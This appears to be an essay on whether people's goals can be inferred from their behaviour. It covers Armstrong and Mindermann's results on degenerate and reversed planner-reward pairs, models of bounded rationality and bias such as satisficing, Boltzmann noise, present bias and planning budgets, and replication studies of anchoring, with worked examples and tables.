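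Armstrong and Mindermann make the idea exact using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million sevens in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print a seven a million times. A million randomly generated digits almost certainly have no such shortcut, so the program has to contain more or less the whole list.

The length depends on the programming language. A language could have a single symbol for the correct account of Nina's wants and biases, which would make that account the simplest in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a *reasonable* language, in which a few basic operations are short to write. A language is c-reasonable if each of these operations takes at most c bits. The operations include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into one of the degenerate pairs, and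 reversing the signs in a pair.

Suppose that c is 100 and that the simplest pair compatible with someone's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy, so the policy takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Turning the policy into the indifferent or greedy pair takes at most another 100 bits, for a total of at most 1,000,200. Reversing the greedy pair brings the total to at most 1,000,300. So all three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is, which is the substance of Proposition 7.

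Proposition 8 concerns the reverse of any pair of planner and reward function, including a sensible pair. If a planner p and a reward function R produce a policy, then −p and −R produce the same policy, where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Writing two minus signs takes few bits, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity. In the reverse of the sensible account, Nina wants to avoid lunch at the café and succeeds, so her regret is 0 instead of 6.

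Both propositions have proofs, but they are useful only if c is small compared with the policy's complexity. The reviewer who noticed the resemblance to Everitt and colleagues' theorem also complained that an early formal version set no upper limit on c. If the basic operations took as many bits as a human policy, "nearly as simple" would mean very little. It is hard to think of an ordinary programming language where they would, since a minus sign is one character.

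Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would not affect the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The reward function in the greedy pair seems vulnerable, because the planner has to evaluate the whole policy again for each action it compares. However, planners can avoid this repeated work in both the greedy and reversed greedy pairs if they can read the reward function's program instead of only querying its values.

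Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple would not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent explanation for some of Nina's situations and the greedy one for the rest. For example, she would be indifferent at home, and at the shop she would want only to do what she does there. This combination spreads the complexity between the planner and the reward function without making either more believable.

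### Regret as extra information

A sensible pair could still be the simplest of all, with the degenerate pairs a few hundred bits more complex. If so, an observer who always chose the simplest explanation would choose well. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair for a human policy is not close to being the simplest compatible pair (Conjecture 9 in their 2018 paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference). They argue for this but do not prove it.

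A sensible planner-reward pair determines the person's policy and their regret in every situation. Anyone with the pair and a description of the environment can calculate that Nina loses 6 at the shop, how much she would lose if the doughnuts were stale, and how much she loses because of an anchor when she buys chocolates. A short program can do all these calculations, so describing the pair must take at least nearly as many bits as describing the policy and the regrets together.

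Suppose that describing the policy takes 1,000,000 bits and that describing the regrets takes another 200,000 even once the policy is known. The sensible pair then takes at least about 1,200,000 bits. A degenerate pair, such as one in which regret is always 0 or always 1 per step, takes only slightly more than 1,000,000 because its regrets need almost no extra bits.

The rest of the argument follows if the regrets add 200,000 bits, but nobody has shown that they add anything like that many. In their first version, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that their measure of irrationality was complex even for someone who knew the policy, and derived a theorem from that assumption. The reviewer objected that the assumption was strong and that the paper did not justify it, but found their later explanation convincing. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged in the same version that a simple way of getting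 from a policy to its irrationality would undermine the assumption. No one seems to have found one for humans, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because we have no full description of a human policy to test one on.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour does. A commenter there doubts this, because behaviour contains a great deal of information that has nothing to do with wants. The way someone ties their shoelaces is an example. But any pair of biases and preferences has to reproduce the whole policy, so irrelevant detail makes every compatible pair longer and gives the sensible one no advantage.

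The commenter was told that a fully rational account, on which people always take the action they want to, explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases. This is plausible as a description of the greedy pair, but as an argument it assumes what is in dispute, since a biased planner with a sensible goal might be the shortest way to produce the behaviour.

### Does more information mean more complexity?

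A critic can take this point further. A program that squares each number in turn is the shortest description of a list of the first thousand square numbers, or close to it, yet it contains information that the list does not, including what the next entry would be. In the same way, the shortest program for the policy could be a pair that also determines the regrets. If so, each degenerate pair would contain the sensible one. The indifferent planner, for example, must produce Nina's actions somehow, and the shortest way would be to run her real planner on her real reward function. A search that started with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first.

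Listing a chess program's move for every possible position would take an impossibly long list, while the rule "search a few moves ahead and choose the best result" is short. The shortest account of its play would therefore probably look like a goal and a way of pursuing it. People might resemble the chess program in this respect, though the objection does not show that they do. It does show that complexity and extra information are not enough to establish Conjecture 9. One would have to show that something simpler than a sensible pair of goal and planning method produces the same behaviour.

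The critic can add that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would count equally against physics. Physicists explain events with starting conditions and laws that determine what follows from them. This pair also has degenerate versions. One has no starting conditions and a single enormous law that lists every event in history. Another puts the list in the starting conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of history. But the enormous law implies that the tides would be exactly the same with a heavier moon. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature.

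The analogy is good, but I would not expect it to settle the matter, because physicists can check so much of their work by prediction. An observer who knew everything Nina ever does would have nothing left to predict about her behaviour, but would still have to decide what to give her for lunch. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting people from satisfying their preferences when it discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes how we predict things by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. An explanation that predicts Nina perfectly may be useless to someone who wants to satisfy her preferences.

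Physicists do care about more than prediction, as the question about the moon shows, and for such questions they need to separate laws from starting conditions correctly. But they can observe the same laws acting on countless different starting conditions, every time somebody drops a ball, whereas nobody can observe Nina's planner acting on a different reward function. A single law that applies to every ball is much shorter than a separate description of each drop. The part of Nina's planner that deals with goals she never has doesn't shorten the description of her behaviour, so the shortest program for that behaviour could leave it out.

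The shortest program might not divide into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong expects that quantities that are simple to extract from a policy will usually mix preferences, beliefs and biases. Someone would then have to decide which parts to respect and which to correct.

Excluding the degenerate pairs by name would not help much. Excluding three pairs takes only a couple of bits, but slightly altered versions of them, such as the mixture of indifference and greed described above, would take their place. Excluding those takes more bits, and continuing this way may end with writing out the sensible pair by hand. However, if the sensible pair really is the simplest, nothing needs excluding, so this argument works only if Conjecture 9 is at least roughly right.

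### The reversed goal

Proposition 8 is still a problem even if the critic is right about everything else. Suppose that "wants to win and chooses good moves" is the shortest account of a chess player. Then "wants to lose and is exceptionally bad at it" is only a few bits longer. Under a common way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If these were the only two candidates and the reversed one were two bits longer, it would still have a probability of one in five. Which is shorter could even depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

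An assistant that gets the sign of someone's goal wrong will work towards the worst result it can find. Reversals of this kind are usually harmless in science. For example, physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on all electric charges, adjust their equations to match, and still make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more lifelike case in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Calling is sensible in either case, given what she believes, even though the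 two goals are exact opposites for this hand.

Ordinarily we would find out by watching Alice on another occasion, such as when she already knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would need many assumptions about people to interpret what she did. We make these assumptions so easily that we hardly notice them, which may be why the sensible explanation seems so simple to us. Armstrong suggests that people interpret one another partly by projecting their own preferences and beliefs. The sensible pair might well be short in a programming language with that ability built in, but someone would first have to write the ability down.

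Examining how Alice thinks might help where observing her actions does not. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. Even then, we would be trusting that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain don't have names.

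## How a biased or limited chooser is modelled

Regret compares what a person does with the best policy, which may be one that no human could follow. A perfect chess player, for example, would never fail to win from a winning position. No human can play that well, so everyone has a large regret relative to perfect play, and the size of that regret does not show whether they could have done any better.

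A more attainable standard is the *bounded optimum*, the best policy available to a chooser with given limits of time, memory or computation. It splits regret into two parts:

regret = (value of the best policy − value of the bounded optimum) + (value of the bounded optimum − value of the actual policy).

The first part is the cost of the person's limits. The second is what they could have gained despite those limits.

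How regret splits into avoidable and unavoidable parts depends on what counts as a limit. If Nina and Sofia cannot help halving future rewards, neither can walk past the doughnut shop, so their bounded optimum, the best either can do from home, is the long street, worth 8. Sofia's regret of 1 then comes entirely from her limits. Nina's regret of 6 consists of 1 from her limits and 5 that she could have avoided by taking the long street. If both could resist the doughnut by trying harder, their bounded optimum would be 9, and all of their regret would be avoidable.

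### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people with limited minds do well to take the first option that is good enough, instead of searching for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, this person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

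How good an option must be before a chooser should accept it depends on how much effort it takes to look further. Suppose a diner has an endless menu, and each dish is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her. Working out how much she would enjoy a dish takes mental effort equivalent to 0.2 on the same scale. If she has found a dish worth a, the next one has a (10 − a)/10 chance of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (10 − a)/2. The average gain from considering one more dish is therefore (10 − a)²/20, before subtracting the effort. This gain equals the effort of 0.2 when a is 8, so she should take the first dish worth at least 8.

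| Lowest worth she accepts | Dishes considered, on average | Average worth of the meal | Average effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |

Someone who could judge every dish without effort would get a meal worth almost 10, so the diner loses 2 because of her limits. If she settles for 5, she loses another 0.9. If she holds out for 9, she eats better than she would with the ideal standard but loses another 0.5 because choosing is so tiring.

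### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, complained that Simon's work had not led to a general account of how a limited chooser should choose. Researchers could calculate the best standard for a satisficer in certain problems, but they took it for granted that the chooser would satisfice. Russell and Subramanian's alternative considers every program that a given machine can run:

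bounded-optimal program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest expected value V(l, M, E) in the environments E.

A program that followed every line of a chess game to its end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. Perfect rationality means making the right move at every moment, which no machine can do if working out the move takes longer than the game allows. The bounded optimum is the best program a given machine can run, and it always exists. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, although their number has about 20 million digits. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is, which makes the standard hard to apply.

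For simpler machines, Russell and Subramanian could prove what the best program is. One of their examples is a mail sorter, which has to read an address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three rules for doing this, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The best program uses the 7-second rule if the next letter always comes after 8 seconds, and the 5-second rule if it always comes after 6. An observer who did not know about the shorter deadline might conclude that the machine had become worse at reading addresses or no longer had the goal of sorting letters correctly.

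### Can a cost of thinking excuse anything?

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people and call it *resource-rational analysis*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making a decision, and the best one is

the heuristic, among those the brain can carry out, with the highest value of (expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort).

Lieder and Griffiths believe that people have already acquired good heuristics for most of their decisions through evolution, learning and childhood development, so they do not have to solve this problem themselves.

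*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* offers a proof that the adaptation problem evolution would have to solve to find the best heuristics is itself intractable, meaning roughly that the work needed to solve it grows far faster than the size of the problem. Evolution could still have found good heuristics. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could in theory redescribe many biases as the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' surroundings, but they expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also point out that what evolution selects for differs from what we want. A taste for sugar that once kept people alive may not help someone who wants to be healthy at eighty.

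A more basic objection is that a modeller who can set any penalty for thinking can make any behaviour optimal. Suppose resisting a doughnut in front of her lowers Nina's utility by more than 6, and thinking about the doughnut shop before leaving home lowers it by more than 5. Then eating the doughnut is the best she can do, and her avoidable regret is zero. We can do the same for anyone by assigning no penalty to the thoughts behind their actual behaviour and a prohibitive penalty to all other thoughts. They are then at their bounded optimum whatever they want, so we learn as little as we do from the degenerate pairs.

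The method is open to this objection because its last step lets researchers revise their assumed limits when the predictions turn out wrong. A simulation in *Pause before action* shows how much can depend on the assumed penalty for thinking time. With no penalty, the benefit of thinking longer levels off but never falls. Once the researchers add a penalty that rises steadily with time, the net benefit peaks at a time that depends on how steeply they make the penalty rise.

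Defenders of the method can reply that a cost of thinking lets us predict more than the choice it was introduced to explain. If the diner accepts dishes worth 8 or more, we can infer that considering a dish costs her 0.2. We can then predict that she will consider five dishes on average, and that if every dish became worth twice as much, she would become choosier and hold out for about 17.2 instead of 16. If she held out for 16, we would have to say that thinking had also become twice as tiring, and we would probably need a similar adjustment for the next menu.

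Chess offers a real test of how people decide how long to think, because a chess engine can estimate how much a player would gain by thinking about a position, and the clock shows how much time that thinking uses up. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* applies this to a large collection of online games and reports that players' move times reflect both the benefit of thinking and the disadvantage of having less time left.

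People can also fall short of the bounded optimum. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judge whether more dots are moving left or right and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Researchers calculated how much evidence people should collect before answering and found that they collect too much, although the usual complaint is that people decide too quickly. The finding shows that the theory can't be used to excuse all behaviour.

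This reply works only if we know how much the choice matters to the person. A diner who takes the first tolerable dish may find choosing exhausting, or she may not care much about lunch. Her behaviour shows only how the effort of choosing compares with how much she values a better dish. To separate the two, we would have to watch her make a choice when we already knew how much she cared about it.

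Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their analysis as a method for building theories. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes go further and claim that people are in fact resource-rational. That claim matters here because it assumes that the avoidable part of regret is zero. Researchers still use the approach; for example, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a version of it to reading in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*.

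### Errors as noise

The doughnut example shows which errors a Boltzmann-rational planner can and cannot express. At the shop, Robin can have the café, worth 10, or the doughnut, worth 4. He eats the doughnut one time in six, so he chooses the café five times as often. The formula gives odds of exp(6β) to 1 in favour of the café, so exp(6β) = 5 and β = ln 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.27.

Once β is fixed, the formula predicts Robin's average loss in any other choice. If two options differ by D, he takes the worse one and loses D with probability 1/(1 + exp(βD)), so his average loss is D/(1 + exp(βD)).

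| Difference between the two options | Chance of taking the worse one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.09 |

The average loss is greatest, at about 1.04, when the options differ by about 4.8. A Boltzmann-rational person makes many small mistakes and very few large ones. This seems reasonable for someone picking a queue at the supermarket, but it poorly describes people who smoke for forty years against their own wishes.

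The formula does not even fit Robin very well. At home, the two streets differ by 1 if he chooses optimally afterwards, so the formula predicts that he will take the long street 43% of the time, but he never does. Some researchers let β vary with the situation, which would solve this problem, but they then need to know how β varies, and they can no longer use Robin's behaviour at the shop to predict what he will do at home.

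Nina eats the doughnut every time, which raises the same problem as the steady smoker, because no β above zero makes the worse of two options more likely. If there are many bad options, a Boltzmann-rational person can make mistakes most of the time, but no single mistake will be more likely than the best choice. A negative β would make the doughnut more likely than the café, but it would also make Nina favour the worse option everywhere else, including on a street with a broken bridge. The formula therefore cannot describe a person who chooses sensibly in most situations and repeats the same mistake in one.

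It is also unclear whether the randomness is a mistake at all. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes choosers who trade the value of their actions against the cost of processing information, for example the effort of departing from a default. The best policy for such a chooser is random to some degree. The Boltzmann formula follows exactly if Robin's default is to toss a coin and departing from it costs

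(1/β) × the sum, over the options, of p × ln(p ÷ ½),

where p is the probability of choosing each option. With Robin's β, going to the café every time is worth 10 minus a cost of about 2.6, which leaves 7.4. Tossing a coin is free and worth 7. Going to the café five times in six is worth 9 minus a cost of about 0.9, which leaves 8.1, and no other mixture does better. So Robin's loss of 1 at the shop may be a pure mistake or may come entirely from his limits, and the formula gives the same probabilities in both cases.

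### Present bias and false beliefs

Observers can describe Nina better by building her particular bias into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for present bias using *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. If k is 1 and a step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But they also prefer $110 in 31 days, which feels like $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

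In this model, a naive person predicts their later choices using the discounts that apply now, while a sophisticated person knows that the delay d will be reset to zero when they make those choices. Evans and colleagues also added Boltzmann noise to every choice, so their planner can make random errors as well as systematic ones.

The predicted regret can be very sensitive to details. Suppose the doughnut shop is one step from home, and the café and the afternoon are each two steps away. Ignoring noise, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter walks past the doughnuts if k is below 0.75 and has a regret of 0. If k is between 0.75 and about 0.77, she takes the long street, like Sofia, and has a regret of 1. If k is any higher, she discounts lunch so heavily from home that the long street no longer seems worth the extra effort. She takes the short street, knowing that she will eat the doughnut,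 and has a regret of 6. Sofia makes the detour because she halves all future rewards, however distant they are. Both women are sophisticated and present-biased, but a hyperbolic discounter would take Sofia's route only if her k happened to fall in a range about 0.02 wide.

Evans and colleagues met a similar difficulty. Naivety and sophistication could explain the walks they studied only if the rewards lay within a narrow range, so their model gave more weight to other explanations, such as false beliefs. Someone who walks a long way round to the vegetarian café may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The planner represents such beliefs as probabilities, which the walker updates on seeing the shop. The false belief adds to regret if she could have checked the opening hours on her phone, because a better policy was then available. If she had no way to find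 out, the wasted walk is bad luck, like the fall from Savage's ladder.

Evans and colleagues tested whether these explanations seem natural to people. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker was well informed. They then rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for a walk like Nina's and avoiding temptation for one like Sofia's.

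In another experiment, people saw one walk with no background and wrote their own explanations (31 people for the first walk and 40 for the second). They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop better than another. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the people's. People seem to explain a walk by temptation mainly when they already have some reason to think the walker wanted something else.

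This agreement with human judges is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the inferences are right. The walkers were invented, so the only facts about what they wanted were those the researchers had put in. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. An observer using this method also has to think of the right bias in advance, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred goal.

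### Errors from too little planning

Some mistakes happen because a good option is hard to find. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) describe someone who goes to an orange star in one maze, where it is easy to find, but settles for a blue star in another, where finding the orange one takes a harder search. The route to the orange star is equally good in both mazes. A Boltzmann-rational person would be equally likely to take it in both, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to discover.

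Jacob and colleagues give the planner a *budget*, which is the number of steps it can search before it has to act. Budgets may vary from one choice to the next, so

probability of a in s = the sum, over all budgets b, of (probability of having budget b) × (probability that a search of length b leads to a).

One way to model a limited chooser is to use a search method that can stop at any moment and still produce an answer. A single long search then gives a prediction of what a person would do with every smaller computing budget, so it is practical to infer budgets and rewards together.

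In the doughnut example, someone who considers only the next reward takes the short street because it is less effort, and eats the doughnut because 8 is better than nothing. Her regret is 6, the same as Nina's. If she can plan two steps ahead, she still sets out for the doughnut, because she cannot see as far as lunch from the start. At the shop she notices the bad afternoon and the café, changes her mind and walks on, so her regret is 0. Unlike Nina, she would benefit from a little more time to think, and an observer could use this to tell them apart.

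Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated walkers with planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, in mazes with five exits. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's fitted β barely differed between the walker who looked one step ahead and the one who looked twenty steps ahead. But the walkers planned exactly as the method assumed, so the test shows only that the method works under ideal conditions.

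The next test used 948 games in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out from three. If two of the colours are purple, a good speaker might call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will understand a word. When Jacob and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups by how often they won, they inferred that the weakest players did no such reasoning, while stronger players sometimes did. The budget model hardly improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant, with 84.0% correct, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a model with no reasoning about the other player. When they grouped the games by difficulty instead, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann one, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

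The results for chess were similar. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by rating, the budget model predicted 44.2% of human moves. A model that varied how the search explores instead of how long it lasts predicted 43.8%, and a model that copied human moves without searching predicted 42.1%.

The fitted budgets are more interesting than these small gains. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, although nothing in the fitting indicated which groups should think more. Independent checks like this can answer the objection about freely chosen costs.

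However, Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets to whole groups of human players, although their formula would allow an estimate for each player. They also assumed that everyone was trying to win. The simulated walkers were the only test of whether the method could infer a goal and a limit at the same time.

### Learning the planner from data

An observer could try to learn a person's planner instead of guessing which biases the person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to turn a maze and a reward function into a policy. Once the network imitates someone's planning well, one can search for the reward function that would make the network behave as the person does. In principle, such a network can represent a very wide range of errors, and therefore almost any pattern of regret.

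Behaviour alone cannot identify the planner, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. One also required knowing what the person wanted in some of the mazes, so that the network could learn the planner from those mazes. The other required the person to be close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network to fit the person's behaviour. This version therefore assumes that the person's regret is small before inferring what they want.

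They tested both versions on twelve simulated people. The first six were an optimal planner, a naive present-biased planner, a sophisticated present-biased planner, one who saw only a short way ahead, one who was overconfident and one who was underconfident. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise. Each maze was a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the most it could earn by pursuing the true one.

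| How the method models the person | All twelve | Optimal | Naive | Naive with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Network, learns from mazes with known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Network, learns with neither kind of help | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
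| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal choice | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

When every method used the network, learning the planner was better on average than assuming optimal or Boltzmann-rational choice. But the network was a rather inaccurate planner. For an optimal person, replacing it with an exact calculation raised the score from under 90% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the loss from the network's inaccuracy was far larger than the gain from learning the biases.

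Their figures support this conclusion only for people whose choices aren't noisy. For the noisy naive planner, the exact method scored 47.7%, while the network trained on known goals scored 98.5%. The task may also partly explain the exact method's success with the other naive planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimal choice works well if the person eventually reaches the best square, because the observer then only needs to know where that square is. Nina never reaches the café, so she would be a harder test. The type of network dates from 2016, and Shah and colleagues expected better ones to improve the results.

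The network that learned without help predicted behaviour best, although the goals it inferred were almost worthless. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's actions. The network with a near-optimal start predicted 63.6%, and the exact method, which had inferred that planner's goals almost perfectly, predicted only 25.7%. The figures are low partly because several actions are often equally good. Even so, choosing a method by how well it predicted behaviour would have meant choosing one of the two worst at inferring what the person wanted.

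Real people would be harder to learn from. The version that used known goals had 7,000 examples, each pairing a goal with a complete policy for a maze, and nobody could collect anything like that for Nina. Shah and colleagues also think that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so even a thorough study of how Nina plays chess might reveal little about how she chooses lunch. Pooling many people's choices would supply more data, but a planner learned from them would describe Nina only if she had the same biases as the others.

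## Why a sample's average bias does not give one person's

Psychologists who study anchoring have long asked whether people share the bias to the same degree. Armstrong and Mindermann used anchoring as their example when they asked whether one can quantify a bias for a single person. Psychologists have measured the average effect of anchors many times, but they have had much less success scoring individuals for it.

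### Prices from social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed six products to 55 business students. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases under a procedure that draws a price at random and sells the product at that price if the buyer's stated maximum is at least that high. Since the stated maximum doesn't affect the price, buyers do best to state it honestly.

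The digits had nothing to do with the products, yet students with high numbers offered far more.

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth | Correlation between number and offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |

The students were much more consistent about which products were better. Over 95% of them, for example, valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

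### One anchor per person

A student whose number ends in 87 considers paying $87 for the chocolates. To know how this affected her offer, we would need to know what she would have offered if her number had ended in 12, which nobody observes. The experimenters instead compare her group's average offer with another group's. If the numbers are unrelated to taste and income, the difference is a good estimate of the average effect.

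We can learn very little from the comparison about how the effect varies between people. Suppose that half of the students with low numbers offer $10 and half offer $20, while half of those with high numbers offer $20 and half offer $30. A high number may add $10 to everyone's offer. Or it may add $20 for the half who would otherwise have offered $10 and nothing for the other half, who are immune to the anchor. Either way, the offers in each group would be the same, so a larger sample would not show which is true.

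We can't measure one person's bias just by asking them twice, with a low anchor and then a high one, as another experiment by Ariely and colleagues shows. They asked 44 students how much money they would want for listening to each of three sounds, which were different but about equally unpleasant. Before naming each price, the students considered whether they would accept a particular sum. For some students, these sums rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the others they fell from 90 to 50 to 10.

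| Order of anchors | Price of first sound | Price of second sound | Price of third sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
| 90, 50, 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

On the first sound, the two groups differ by 39.3 cents. But the first group raised its own price by only 11.8 cents between the 10-cent anchor and the 90-cent one, and the second group lowered its price by only 9.7 cents. Comparing each student's own prices under the two anchors would therefore have shown less than a third of the effect. The first anchor still influenced prices at the end, when students who had just considered 10 cents asked for more than students who had just considered 90.

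### How strong is the average effect?

Later experimenters often found weaker effects than the first experimenters did. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory, with similar products and random numbers from a computer. When 79 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell the products, the correlations between their prices and their random numbers ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. When 78 students stated the most they would pay, all six correlations were slightly negative. When 108 students priced simple lotteries, the largest correlation was 0.08.

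Fudenberg and colleagues still think anchoring is real, because in the first selling experiment the students with the highest numbers asked for more than those with the lowest for all six products. They suggest that their results may differ from the original ones because people find it easier to ignore a number that a computer has just produced than one based on their social security number. In an earlier study by other researchers, a third of the participants said they thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative.

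In *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment with the unpleasant sounds on 116 students in Bologna. The 36 who first considered 10 cents asked for 19.6 cents on average, and the 40 who first considered 50 cents asked for 25.2. The difference was 29%, compared with 50% in the original. The 29% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and it disappeared when very high prices were counted at face value instead of being capped at just over a euro.

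In a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif argued that Maniadis and his co-authors had wrongly interpreted these results as a failure to replicate the original. They pointed out that nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and people round them, so someone whose true price doubled from 3 cents to 6 might say 5 both times. They calculated that the Bologna data were compatible both with no effect and with a percentage effect much larger than the original.

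The reply is right that the experiment was too imprecise to show that anchoring is absent. The case for an effect as large as the original is weaker. The original effect was about 0.94 standard deviations, while the Bologna estimate was 0.26, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.7. However, the original estimate was also imprecise, with an interval that went down to 0.5. Maniadis and colleagues could not check it against the original data, which had been lost, and they did not claim that their own experiment was conclusive.

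*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of anchoring in buying and selling prices and found a moderate average effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. The effect was larger outside laboratories and when anchors were not random, and smaller when people were selling. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference.

Anchoring looks stronger in research that is not limited to prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors across many kinds of judgement and reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, then about 72% of the time a random person who saw the high anchor gives a higher answer than a random person who saw the low one. The average remains large after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

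So the average itself depends on who takes part, what they are judging and where the anchor comes from. A researcher who wanted to apply an average to Nina would first have to choose which one to use.

### From average bias to average regret

Even if we knew the average bias, we could not work out the average regret from it. Suppose the earlier shopper, who values a box of chocolates at $10, takes part in the random-price procedure, and an anchor leads her to state a maximum of $15. If every price between $0 and $100 is equally likely, there is a 5% chance that the price falls between $10 and $15, and she then overpays by $2.50 on average. Her expected regret is 5% of $2.50, or 12.5 cents. If she states $5 instead, her expected regret is also 12.5 cents, because she misses bargains at prices between $5 and $10.

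In this procedure, an error of e dollars costs e²/200 dollars on average, so regret is proportional to the square of the error. For any set of errors,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

Suppose one shopper states $2 too much and another states $2 too little. Their average error is 0, but their average squared error is 4. If both had stated $1 too much, their average error and average squared error would both have been 1. An experiment that reported only the average error would find no bias in the first case, although the loss, measured by squared error, is four times as large as in the second.

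The variance has two sources. Some people may be consistently more biased than others, and each person's errors also vary from one occasion to the next. If we leave out the constant of 1/200, then

average regret = (average bias)² + variance of personal biases + variance of noise.

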